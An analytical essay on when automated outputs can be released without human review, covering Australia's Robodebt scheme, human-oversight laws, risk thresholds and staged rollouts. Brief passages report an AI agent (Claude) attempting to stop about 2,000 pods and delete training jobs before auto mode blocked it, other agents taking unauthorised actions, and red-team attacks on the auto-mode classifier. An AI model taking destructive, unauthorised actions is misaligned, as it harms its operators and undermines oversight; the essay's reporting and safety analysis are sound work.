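A patient in Utah who doesn't want an AI system to renew a prescription can see a doctor instead, but people on welfare can't choose how the government assesses them. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, mostly without an official examining their cases. The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for many of the debts.

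Robodebt, though often discussed alongside failures of AI, used a fixed rule rather than machine learning. The lawyer Raymond Sun makes the same point in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The system divided a person's income over a long period by the number of fortnights in that period. It didn't estimate anyone's likelihood of cheating. Like the deterministic transformations at Meta, the rule worked the same way every time, so one mistake in it affected everyone who met its conditions.

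### How averaging created false debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office receives a total from each employer, often for a whole financial year. Robodebt compared those totals with the income people had reported to the welfare agency. If the figures differed and the person didn't explain why, the system spread the employer's total evenly over the period.

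Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and then loses the job. From January to June they claim benefits and correctly report no income.

| | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Total for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |

Every fortnightly figure is wrong, even though the yearly total is right. The system would calculate that this person had failed to report A$1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefits.

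Suppose a benefit of A$600 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would be entitled to only A$150, so the system would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$6,435 for a person who owes nothing.

The result depended on the dates the employer gave. If the employer had reported that the job ended in December, the system would have spread the A$26,000 over the 13 fortnights worked and found no debt. But employers only had to report the financial year, and exact dates were little help to casual workers whose pay changed from week to week.

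### The checks that Robodebt removed

The Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, had been comparing its records with employers' tax data for years. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year and investigated the riskiest 20,000, according to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). A compliance officer would read the file and contact the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer could legally require the employer to provide detailed pay records.

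For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 reviews, nearly 40 times as many. It could do this only by dropping most of the officers' work. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme describes the new process in its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The system sent a letter asking the recipient to go online and explain the discrepancy. The department no longer asked employers for records, and it left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would use the website. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation. The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", in a passage quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

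These changes also moved the burden of proof from the department to recipients, who now had to show that they didn't owe the debt. Sometimes this took payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Some letters went to old addresses, and people who never saw them got a debt by default. In the department's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so it had good reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

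Glenn describes one recipient, Ms C, who had studied and worked for several casual employers in 2013. She used the online system, agreed that the yearly totals were correct and received a debt of A$4,386.09. She asked for a reassessment, but a debt collector demanded the full amount while she was waiting. When an officer reassessed the case by hand, the debt fell to A$507.55. She told the Minister for Social Services that she had lost a job because of the stress.

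### Why complaints and rulings did not stop it

By January 2017 the Australian media were running many stories about false debts, and the country's main welfare council had told the responsible minister that averaging was inaccurate. The department paused the system to improve it, and the Ombudsman investigated.

Glenn criticised the letters, the website and the lack of support, but concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. This avoided the main problem, that a yearly total can't prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. Glenn was also reassured that about 20% of the people who made contact turned out to owe nothing, much the same as under the manual process. But that figure didn't count false debts among people who never replied. The similarity should also have been worrying, because the manual reviews had covered only the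 riskiest cases, and a system that took in many more low-risk cases should have cleared a larger share of them.

Officials had also misled the Ombudsman. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which oversaw welfare policy, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. When the Ombudsman asked for this advice, senior officials handed it over but falsely claimed that the scheme had since changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that one senior official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading the Ombudsman, and another by misleading colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because key admissions couldn't be used in a criminal court.

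Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and some won because its members ruled that averaging income alone was not evidence of a debt. The department corrected those people's debts and went on averaging everyone else's income. It didn't appeal to a higher level of the tribunal, where a defeat would have been harder to ignore. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients had no easy way to learn that people had won on the same point.

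The scheme ended only after two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings without a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, said that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government stopped relying on it alone in November.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These are the latest official totals, from the June 2026 Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives a higher count of 526,000 people for a similar sum.

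The government has refunded or cancelled the debts. It also paid about A$112 million under an earlier settlement, and the judgment approved another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered for a share. They can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or an individual assessment that may give them more. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028.

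The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, a clear route to review, and a body with the power to audit such systems. It also recommended that agencies publish their rules for experts to examine, and that the tribunal publish important first-level rulings. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle.

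### Laws that keep a person in the decision

Several jurisdictions already had laws requiring human involvement in some automated decisions, or have since passed them. These laws differ in when a person becomes involved and what that person must do.

| Law | When a person is involved | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR, Article 22) | Before a significant decision, or on request where an exception applies | Consider all the relevant data, with the authority and competence to change the result |
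| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Usually afterwards, on request | Be meaningfully involved, which ministers can define further |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | While a high-risk system is in use | Understand its limits, guard against over-reliance, and be able to override or stop it |
| California's health insurance law | Before a denial on medical grounds | Be a clinician competent in the issue, and consider the patient's own history and circumstances |
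| Arizona's health insurance law | Before a denial on medical grounds | Be a medical director who exercises independent judgment |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The right applies whether or not the system uses AI, so it would cover a scheme like Robodebt in Europe, although a government could pass a law to authorise one.

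The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An organisation therefore can't avoid the rule just by adding a person who nearly always follows the score. The court didn't say how often the person must depart from it, and a low rate of disagreement can also mean the scores are good.

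The UK inherited Article 22 but replaced it through the 2025 Act, whose new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if asked. The new rules may protect people who ask as well as the old one did. But if people asked at the rate they responded in the Robodebt pilots, about 60% of decisions would never be reviewed by a human.

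The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and the organisations that use them must assign overseers with the necessary training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14, on human oversight, was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

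Even then, Article 14 probably wouldn't cover a new Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to include software that only follows rules written entirely by people. This is a serious gap if the purpose is to protect people from bad automated decisions, since a fixed rule can do as much damage as a learned one.

California's law, in force since January 2025, avoids this problem by covering any "algorithm, or other software tool" that an insurer uses to judge whether care is medically necessary. Arizona's rule took effect in July 2026. Texas went further in 2025 by prohibiting automated systems from making an adverse decision, even in part. But state insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work.

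### Automatic approvals and human refusals

The US laws let software approve a treatment but require that a person make any decision to refuse it. German data protection law similarly lets an insurer decide a claim automatically if the customer gets what they asked for.

This arrangement saves much of the reviewers' time. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests and its software can approve 8,500 of them. If a clinician needs ten minutes for each request, reviewing only the other 1,500 takes 250 hours, while reviewing all 10,000 would take about 1,670.

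It also sensibly puts the burden of mistakes on the insurer, which chose the software and can audit its approvals. The insurer pays for a scan that the software wrongly approves, whereas a patient wrongly refused a scan may go without treatment, and has to notice the mistake and appeal while ill.

OpenAI can sensibly do the opposite with its own code and let an AI reviewer block changes, because a wrong refusal wastes only an engineer's time. The choice should depend on who is harmed by each kind of mistake and how easily they can correct it, not on whether the answer is yes or no.

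So the asymmetry is less suitable when the person who gets a favourable decision would also be harmed if it is wrong. A patient may want Doctronic to renew a blood thinner, but a mistaken renewal could cause a serious bleed. An overpayment from a welfare agency favours the recipient at first, but the recipient bears much of the cost if the agency can demand the money back years later. A law that requires human involvement in adverse decisions should therefore treat the later demand as a new adverse decision, even if the original payment was automatic.

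There is also a risk for the cases that do reach a person, because under these rules a reviewer sees only the requests that the software didn't approve, and knows this before opening the file. A tired reviewer could easily treat the referral as a recommendation to refuse.

### Green's objection

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer, some require that officials be free to overrule it, and the strictest require "meaningful" human input. Green first objects that most of the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. The students in Skitka's flight experiments and the testers of Claude Code's permission prompts also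 failed to oversee computers reliably.

The second objection follows from the first. If a government can use a controversial system as long as an official signs each decision, the signature makes the system look safe without fixing it. The agency and the software's vendor can then blame the official when something goes wrong. An official who can't review decisions effectively may therefore be worse than having no reviewer, because without one the agency would have to defend the system itself.

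ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software had identified claims where the test didn't match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the report. If the report was accurate, a law that required only a doctor's decision would have changed nothing. California's requirement to consider the patient's own history is much better, but to enforce it, a regulator would need records of how long doctors spent on each claim and which files they opened.

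Robodebt also gives Green's argument some support. Before the website was ready, the department had staff apply the same approach by hand to about 100,000 cases. Staff could listen to people who called, which probably prevented some false debts. But when a recipient didn't respond, they still raised a debt from the tax data. An official put back into that process with the same instructions and no duty to contact employers would have raised many of the same false debts, but more slowly.

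But Green's criticism concerns people who judge a case when the algorithm produces its result, and it is much weaker against review on appeal. The officer who reassessed Ms C's debt had payslips that the system never had, and the tribunal members had the recipient's evidence and the independence to reject averaging altogether. Someone with new information and no stake in the original decision is in a far better position to judge a case than someone asked to confirm a computer's answer.

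A second reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. Green accepts that some decisions need ethical judgment about circumstances that no rule anticipated. An official who can waive a penalty because someone was in hospital is useful even if they are poor at spotting miscalculations. This supports human discretion in cases that need such judgment, though most of the 300,000 claims Cigna rejected probably did not.

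Green proposes making agencies justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions, rather than simply removing the reviewers. An agency would have to show evidence that any human oversight works, publish its justification, and get public approval before going ahead. The burden of proof would be on the agency, whereas Robodebt put it on each recipient.

Robodebt did have institutional approval. Cabinet approved it based on a proposal that didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income wouldn't change. The Ombudsman then accepted an untrue account of the legal advice. An agency willing to mislead those bodies might also mislead the public, so Green's process would have needed someone with the power to demand the original documents.

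Publication would still have made the deception harder. Carney argues that Australia's reforms since the Royal Commission have restored good ways to correct individual decisions but do much less to prevent harm across a whole system. Preventing the harm from the averaging error could have taken little effort. An outside expert who saw the rule could have shown it was wrong before the first letter went out, using just one example of a person who worked for half the year.

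## When release without case-level review is justified

The Australian government stopped examining individual cases in a scheme whose errors were costly and slow to correct, whereas Vercel stopped reviewing code changes that its engineers can quickly undo. The table compares these two examples with the other main ones.

| Case | What is released | What checks it | How far an error can reach | Can it be undone? | How soon is it noticed? | Evidence before release |
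|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | An agent's commands | Fixed rules and a classifier | Anything the agent has access to | Project edits, yes; leaked data, no | At once if something breaks; perhaps never for a leak | Classifier tests, outside attacks and a study of 1,053 testers |
| Vercel | Low-risk code changes | Risk classifier, hard rules, ordinary tests | The public site, sign-up flow and internal tools | Usually, by a revert or rollback | Quickly if a page breaks | Shadow mode, then visible labels |
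| Meta's RADAR | Low-risk code changes | Source's record, risk score, AI review, tests | Thousands of places, if a shared rule is wrong | Usually, by a rollback | Often during the staged release | For runbooks, 60 days without an incident |
| Anthropic's AI reviewers | Changes to lower-risk code | Several AI reviewers, scanners, tests | Anthropic's products and their users | Usually; leaked data, no | No published figure | Trial with human approval, planted faults |
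| OpenAI's manuscripts | Mathematics papers | Lean, for under half of them | Every paper that relies on the result | Yes, by correction or withdrawal | Within a day for one sign error | An unknown amount of expert reading |
| IDx-DR | Diagnoses of eye disease | A specialist, after a positive result only | One patient at a time | A false alarm, yes; lost sight, no | At the specialist visit, or a year or more later | Trial of 900 people with preset bars |
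| Robodebt | Debt notices | The recipient, if they replied | About 433,000 people | Money, years later; distress, no | Early complaints, but the scheme ran until 2019 | Pilots in which about 40% of recipients made contact |

Utah's prescription pilot is not in the table because a physician was still approving every renewal about seven months in.

How soon someone notices an error depends as much on the kind of error as on the system. A low count of known errors is therefore much more reassuring for broken web pages than for leaks of personal data, which can go unnoticed for longer.

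### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose each output has a probability *p* of being wrong, and a wrong output causes an average loss *L*. Releasing outputs without review then costs *pL* per output on average. A reviewer who catches a share *d* of the errors reduces this to *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, but the review itself costs *c*. Review is worthwhile if it saves more than it costs:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

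Here *p* is the chance that an output is wrong even though it passed the software checks, and *d* is the share of those remaining errors that a person catches. *L* should include everyone's losses until somebody corrects the error, so a mistake that people can quickly undo may have a low *L* even if it looks serious. The burden of review, *c*, includes the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay.

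Suppose 0.5% of code changes are faulty and a reviewer catches half of the faults. Each review costs $20, which is $15 for ten minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour plus $5 for the delay.

| Average loss from a fault | Value of reviewing one change | Gain after the $20 cost |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $5 | −$15 |
| $8,000 | $20 | $0 |
| $1 million | $2,500 | $2,480 |

Waiting for review may cost much more than $5. At Vercel, low-risk changes that skipped review merged about two hours sooner at the median, but 58.3 hours sooner at the 90th percentile, according to Phamous and colleagues. In medicine, delay can be the most serious drawback of review, because many patients referred to an eye specialist never go.

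Automated checks are cheap enough to use on almost everything. Vercel's classifier costs about 5.4 cents per assessment. If a check at that price caught half the faults in the example, it would be worth using when the average loss per fault was more than about $22.

An organisation can change every term in the rule. Restricting an agent's permissions mainly lowers *L*. A bad command might cost $1 million if the agent can write to a live customer database, but only $2,000 if it can write only to a copy. With the figures above, restricting the agent to the copy reduces the value of reviewing a command from $2,500 to $5. The estimate of *L* also has to include anything the agent can get other agents to do, which Clinton says he had to learn "the hard way".

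Better checks lower *p*. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic dangerous commands and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier and reports that the classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A similar improvement on ordinary mistakes would reduce *p*, and so the value of human review, by about 40%. Better checks can also lower *d* if the remaining errors are harder for people to see, as seems to have happened in Anthropic's tester study.

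Habituation also lowers *d*. Suppose a code reviewer's catch rate fell over a day from 17% to 5%, about the drop Anthropic measured in its testers over a long session. With an average loss of $50,000, the value of a review would fall from $42.50 to $12.50. A $20 review would be worthwhile at the start of the day but not at the end. The organisation could rotate its reviewers, give them fewer cases or release the outputs without review. It shouldn't keep paying for reviews as if the catch rate were still 17%.

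The rule works best when applied to each risk tier separately. Suppose a company has 10,000 changes, of which 9,900 would cause an average loss of $2,000 if faulty and 100 would cause a loss of $1 million. Reviewing only the 100 dangerous changes would produce a net gain of $248,000. Applied to all the changes together, the rule would favor reviewing every one, but the net gain would be only $99,500 because the other 9,900 reviews lose $15 each. This comparison assumes that the company can identify the dangerous changes, and every change it puts in the wrong tier reduces the advantage of separate tiers.

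### Where the cost rule fails

The rule uses an average loss, which is hard to estimate if rare disasters account for most of the harm. Suppose one error in 10,000 costs $100 million and the rest cost $100 each. The true average is about $10,100, so with the same *p* and *d* a review is worth about $25 and the organisation should pay $20 for it. But after 500 errors, there is about a 95% chance that the organisation has seen no disaster, in which case it would estimate the average loss at $100 and the value of a review at 25 cents.

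Near misses can help correct such an estimate. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop programs across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs that run together) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode blocked the attempt, so it would not appear in a record of actual losses. If an organisation couldn't survive the worst case of an action, even an accurate average would be a poor guide, and it is better to remove the permission for that action altogether than to calculate the value of reviewing it.

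The rule also ignores who bears the loss. Robodebt's false debts appeared in the government's accounts as money recovered, so an official who counted only the department's own losses would have found almost no reason to review them. Including the recipients' losses in *L* corrects the calculation, but the rule would still allow a scheme that harms a few people badly if it saves everyone else enough money. A software company can reasonably accept that trade when it bears most of the loss. The trade is much harder to justify when the people harmed gain nothing from the system and can't opt out.

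Recidiviz, a nonprofit that makes software for prisons and probation services, uses AI to produce notes from meetings between officers and the people they supervise. A wrong note could affect someone's liberty. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) explains that Recidiviz doesn't accept worse outcomes for any individual in exchange for overall improvement. No system that makes errors can fully meet this standard, and neither can a human note-taker, but the standard does justify spending more on preventing serious errors than the cost rule would recommend.

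Finally, *p* is often unknown, though this matters less when *L* is small. At an average loss of $2,000, review in the code example is worthwhile only if *p* is above 2%. Vercel's 671 clean merges put the upper bound on its revert rate well below that. At $1 million, review is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.004%, or one in 25,000, and showing that *p* is lower than that would take about 75,000 cases without a failure. So a trial of a few hundred cases can justify automated release when mistakes are cheap, but not when they are very expensive.

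Also, *p* and *L* must refer to the same kind of error. Far more merged changes need a later fix than a revert, so counting fixes as errors would raise *p*, perhaps above 2%. But the average loss from a fault that a developer fixes without a revert is probably much less than $2,000.

### How long an audit takes to notice a change

An estimate of *p* also stops being useful once the system changes. Suppose a system releases 10,000 outputs a day, 0.2% of them are wrong, and people audit a random 100 of them each day. Then a model update raises the error rate to 1%.

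Over five days, the auditors read 500 outputs. They would expect to find one error at the old rate and five at the new one. The organisation has to choose how many errors should trigger an alarm:

| Errors in five days that trigger an alarm | Chance of an alarm after the change | Chance of a false alarm without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 26% |
| 3 | 88% | 8% |
| 4 | 74% | 2% |

Three is a reasonable compromise, although checking every five days would still produce about six false alarms a year. The system would also release about 400 extra errors (0.8% of 50,000 outputs) in the five days before the alarm, and more if the first check failed to trigger it.

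These figures assume that auditors recognise every error they read. If they catch only half, the chance of an alarm within five days falls from 88% to about 46%. If an organisation stops reviewing each case because its reviewers have become inattentive, its auditors may become inattentive too, though they have fewer cases to read. The organisation can test its auditors by planting known errors in the sample.

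Auditing 500 outputs a day would give the same 88% chance of an alarm after one day instead of five, with about 80 extra errors released instead of 400. At $20 per audit, this would cost an extra $8,000 a day. If each error costs $2,000, catching the change four days sooner would save $640,000. The larger audit would pay for itself if such changes happened more often than about once every 80 days.

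Capping volume also limits the damage, because the number of extra errors depends on how many outputs the system releases. The chance of an alarm depends almost entirely on how many outputs people audit. With 1,000 outputs a day and the same 100 audits, an alarm would be about as likely, but only about 40 extra errors would be released. This is a good reason to start small and raise Meta-style daily caps slowly.

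The rise in *p* can also make case-level review worth its cost. If *d* is 50%, *c* is $20, and an error causes an average loss of $10,000, review is worth only $10 per output at an error rate of 0.2%, but $50 at 1%. When the alarm goes off, outputs should therefore return to case-level review until someone has investigated and found the cause.

### Setting a threshold for release

Many systems give each output a risk score, release those with low enough scores, and send the rest to a person. Statisticians call this *selective prediction*. Meta loosened its risk threshold and then looked at the results. *Conformal risk control*, a method published by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2024, instead lets a team choose an acceptable error rate first and calculate the threshold from it.

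1. The team collects *n* past outputs, gives each a risk score and has people establish which ones were harmful.
2. For each possible threshold, it counts *k*, the number of harmful outputs that the threshold would have released.
3. It chooses the loosest threshold for which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no greater than *α*, the rate it is willing to accept.

*CORA* (2026), a paper on agents that operate mobile apps, applies this method with 1% as its example of *α*. If a team has 999 past outputs, its threshold can release up to nine harmful ones, since (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) is 1%. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next output as harmful and released, which makes the method cautious when there is little data. With 99 past outputs, the threshold can't release any harmful ones. With fewer than 99, no threshold meets the 1% limit, so a person has to review everything. A limit of 0.1% requires at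 least 999 past outputs.

At the 1% setting, the formula in *CORA* limits harmful releases to an average of 1% of all proposed actions, including those that go to a person. *CORA* describes this as a limit of 1% of autonomous actions, but the harmful share of those can be higher. If the system releases only 20% of actions, as many as 5% of those could be harmful without breaking the limit. A team that cares about the error rate among released outputs has to measure it separately.

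The limit also holds only on average over possible sets of past data, so a team with an unlucky set may exceed it. *Learn-Then-Test*, a stricter method, limits the risk with a chosen level of confidence. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that the method tests the hypothesis that a threshold's risk is too high, and accepts the threshold only if the data reject that hypothesis. For a single threshold fixed in advance, a 1% limit with 95% confidence would allow only four harmful releases among 999 past outputs, compared with nine under conformal risk control.

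Both methods assume that past and future outputs are *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that they come from the same mixture of cases and that their order doesn't matter. Drift breaks this assumption, and so does an attacker who keeps rewriting a malicious change until it gets a low score. The methods also depend on correct labels. If reviewers recognised only half of the harmful past outputs, the true rate of harmful releases could be about twice the limit.

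The results can become misleading when the mix of patients changes. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) examines systems that produce a set of possible answers for each patient. The system releases the result if the set contains only "no event" and flags the patient if it contains only "event". If the set contains both answers or neither, a person decides. *CRC-Router* (2026), also on medical AI, points out that a guarantee about such sets doesn't by itself provide a rule for release.

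As with ChestLink's automatic X-ray reports, a larger share of the released results will be wrong where more patients are sick, even if the system handles each kind of patient as it does elsewhere. A hospital that adopts a threshold from a clinic with healthier patients should therefore check the error rate among its own released results.

A system can also meet an overall limit while making too many errors in a dangerous tier. If 1% of its outputs concern payments, every released payment could be wrong without exceeding a 1% limit, provided everything else was right. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses this problem for agents' requests to other software. It sets a separate threshold and risk limit for each role a piece of information plays in a request, and combines roles into one high-risk group when it can't certify them separately.

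The same approach would suit Utah's prescriptions. If a class of drugs had six past renewals, the lowest limit conformal risk control could support would be one in seven, or about 14%. The state would have to group those drugs with other dangerous ones, collect more cases or keep a physician in charge.

*ToolChain-CRC* (2026), another paper on AI agents, notes that sending every case to a person may be safe but doesn't help anyone. Its procedure first finds the thresholds that meet the risk limit, then chooses among them by weighing the remaining risk against the number of human reviews and other interruptions. A drift alarm can also send a case to a person, even after the team has set the threshold. People still have to choose *α* and defend their choice, because the right value depends on *L* and on who bears the loss, and none of these methods can determine it.

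### Conditions that the cases support

Seven conditions make release without case-level review easier to justify. For each condition, at least one case supports it, and another shows what can happen or remain unknown when it is not met.

| Condition | A case that supports it | A case that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | IDx-DR tests only adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Robodebt took in hundreds of thousands of people, including many low-risk cases |
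| Reversible effects | Vercel can revert a change or roll back its site | Claude's apps can send emails and make purchases |
| Measured baseline | Vercel knew its usual revert rate was 1.7% | Customer.io published no incident rate for human-approved code |
| Staged start | Vercel began with labels that had no effect | OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts at once |
| Stopping rule fixed in advance | Vercel set limits on reverts and rollbacks | Utah's agreement had no numerical pass marks |
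| Sampled audits | Anthropic has people check a risk-weighted sample | Vercel relied mainly on reverts and rollbacks |
| Route to a person | IDx-DR's positive results lead to a specialist | Robodebt left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters |

How much each condition matters depends on the case. A proof that Lean has accepted doesn't need a baseline error rate or a staged start to show it is valid, although a person still has to check that it proves the right statement. Reversibility only helps if someone notices the error in time. If an error's effects are severe and permanent, the other six conditions may not be enough, and a person should usually approve each output.

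Narrow scope makes every other condition easier to meet. A trial or baseline applies only to the kind of case it covered, so a system that does one thing needs much less evidence than one that does many. Where possible, software permissions should enforce the scope, because agents at both Anthropic and Bashi AI took actions nobody had authorised.

A staged start is particularly valuable when errors share a cause. The cost rule includes only the loss from the output under review, but an early review may also reveal a fault that would recur in later outputs. If a fault would affect 10,000 outputs and cost $100 each time, catching it in the first one saves $1 million. If there is a 0.5% chance of such a fault and the reviewer would catch it half the time, the first review is worth $2,500. Later reviews are worth less because fewer repeats are left to prevent. Full review followed by sampling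 is therefore often better than reviewing everything forever or reviewing nothing from the start.

Recidiviz gives the clearest example of such a schedule. For its meeting notes, Inagaki describes four phases:

| Phase | Maximum meetings a week | What Recidiviz's reviewers read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Every output, within two business days |
| 2 | 50 | Every output, while an AI evaluator also checks them |
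| 3 | 200 | 10% of outputs, including all those flagged |
| 4 | No limit | A statistically meaningful sample |

Recidiviz sorts errors by their consequences. Recording that someone uses drugs when they said they don't is much worse than recording the wrong timestamp. To enter the next phase, the system must stay within limits on both serious and lesser errors, and these limits get stricter. If errors rise for a sustained period, the system returns to the previous phase. The schedule is well designed, but Inagaki doesn't publish the limits or any results, so it isn't evidence that the notes are safe.

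The length of each phase also matters, because moving on too early would make a problem much harder to find. At the phase 2 maximum of 50 meetings a week, reviewers would have to go about six weeks without finding a serious error to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%. In phase 3 they would read about 20 notes a week. If 1% of notes had serious errors, the chance that 20 random notes included at least one would be less than a fifth.

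A staged rollout is of little use unless poor results can stop it. The low response in Robodebt's pilots was a good reason to stop, but the department expanded the scheme anyway.

A stopping rule should specify the measure, the limit and what happens when the system exceeds it. Vercel specified all three, although its 5.1% limit on reverts was too loose. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* describes controls that let engineers pause automation for only one kind of change after an incident. This is less disruptive than ending the whole programme, so engineers may be more willing to do it when the evidence is still uncertain.

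A system that makes decisions about people needs both audits and a way to appeal to a person, because each can find errors that the other misses. Appeals reveal mistakes that the affected person can recognise and has time to contest, such as a false debt. They won't reveal a missed eye disease or a wrongly approved treatment that the patient wanted. A random audit can find both kinds of error, but only in the small share of cases it covers.

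## Who is accountable and which risks remain

A stopping rule or an audit works only if someone is accountable for it. When a person approves each output, that person is the obvious one to ask about a bad output, provided the records show who it was. Under automated release, nobody approves each output, so people are accountable instead for the permissions they granted, the release threshold they set, the monitoring they arranged, and the decision to stop the system or let it run.

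US securities law has divided responsibility in roughly this way for years, because brokers' computers send orders to the stock market too fast for anyone to approve each one.

### The market access rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker's controls to reject an order before it reaches the market if it would breach a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is out of bounds, or if it looks like a duplicate. It doesn't require a person to approve orders.

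The broker must keep its financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It can assign some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but it remains responsible for those checks. Its surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

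Under a similar rule for coding agents, a senior manager would certify that the permissions, release thresholds and alarms work, but wouldn't vouch for any particular change. A company that bought its agent from an AI developer would still be accountable for what it let the agent do.

Brokers' risk paperwork is fairly cheap. The SEC estimates that about 500 brokers each spend 160 hours a year on it, plus $20,500 on hardware and software, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*. At the SEC's hourly rate, that is about $92,000 per broker.

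### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital Americas accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares when its order router failed on 1 August 2012. The router was ordinary software, not AI. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains the failure step by step.

A Knight technician installing new code on eight servers missed one, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function that split large orders into small ones. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. A counter used to stop Power Peg once an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter and didn't retest Power Peg. On the server the technician missed, the reused setting therefore switched on Power Peg, which sent orders indefinitely.

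The router produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million.

| Responsibility | What the rule required | What Knight had |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Controls that reject erroneous and duplicate orders | No check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
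| Threshold | Capital limits that block further orders | A $2 million limit on the account involved, with no automatic block |
| Monitoring | Immediate trade reports and regular reviews of the controls | A screen that showed positions but not limits, and sent no alerts |
| Stopping | A system for dealing with problems promptly | No guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |

If Knight's $6.65 billion of unwanted positions built up at a steady rate, they passed the $2 million limit in less than a second. Nobody watching a screen could have enforced the limit that quickly, so it needed an automatic block to work.

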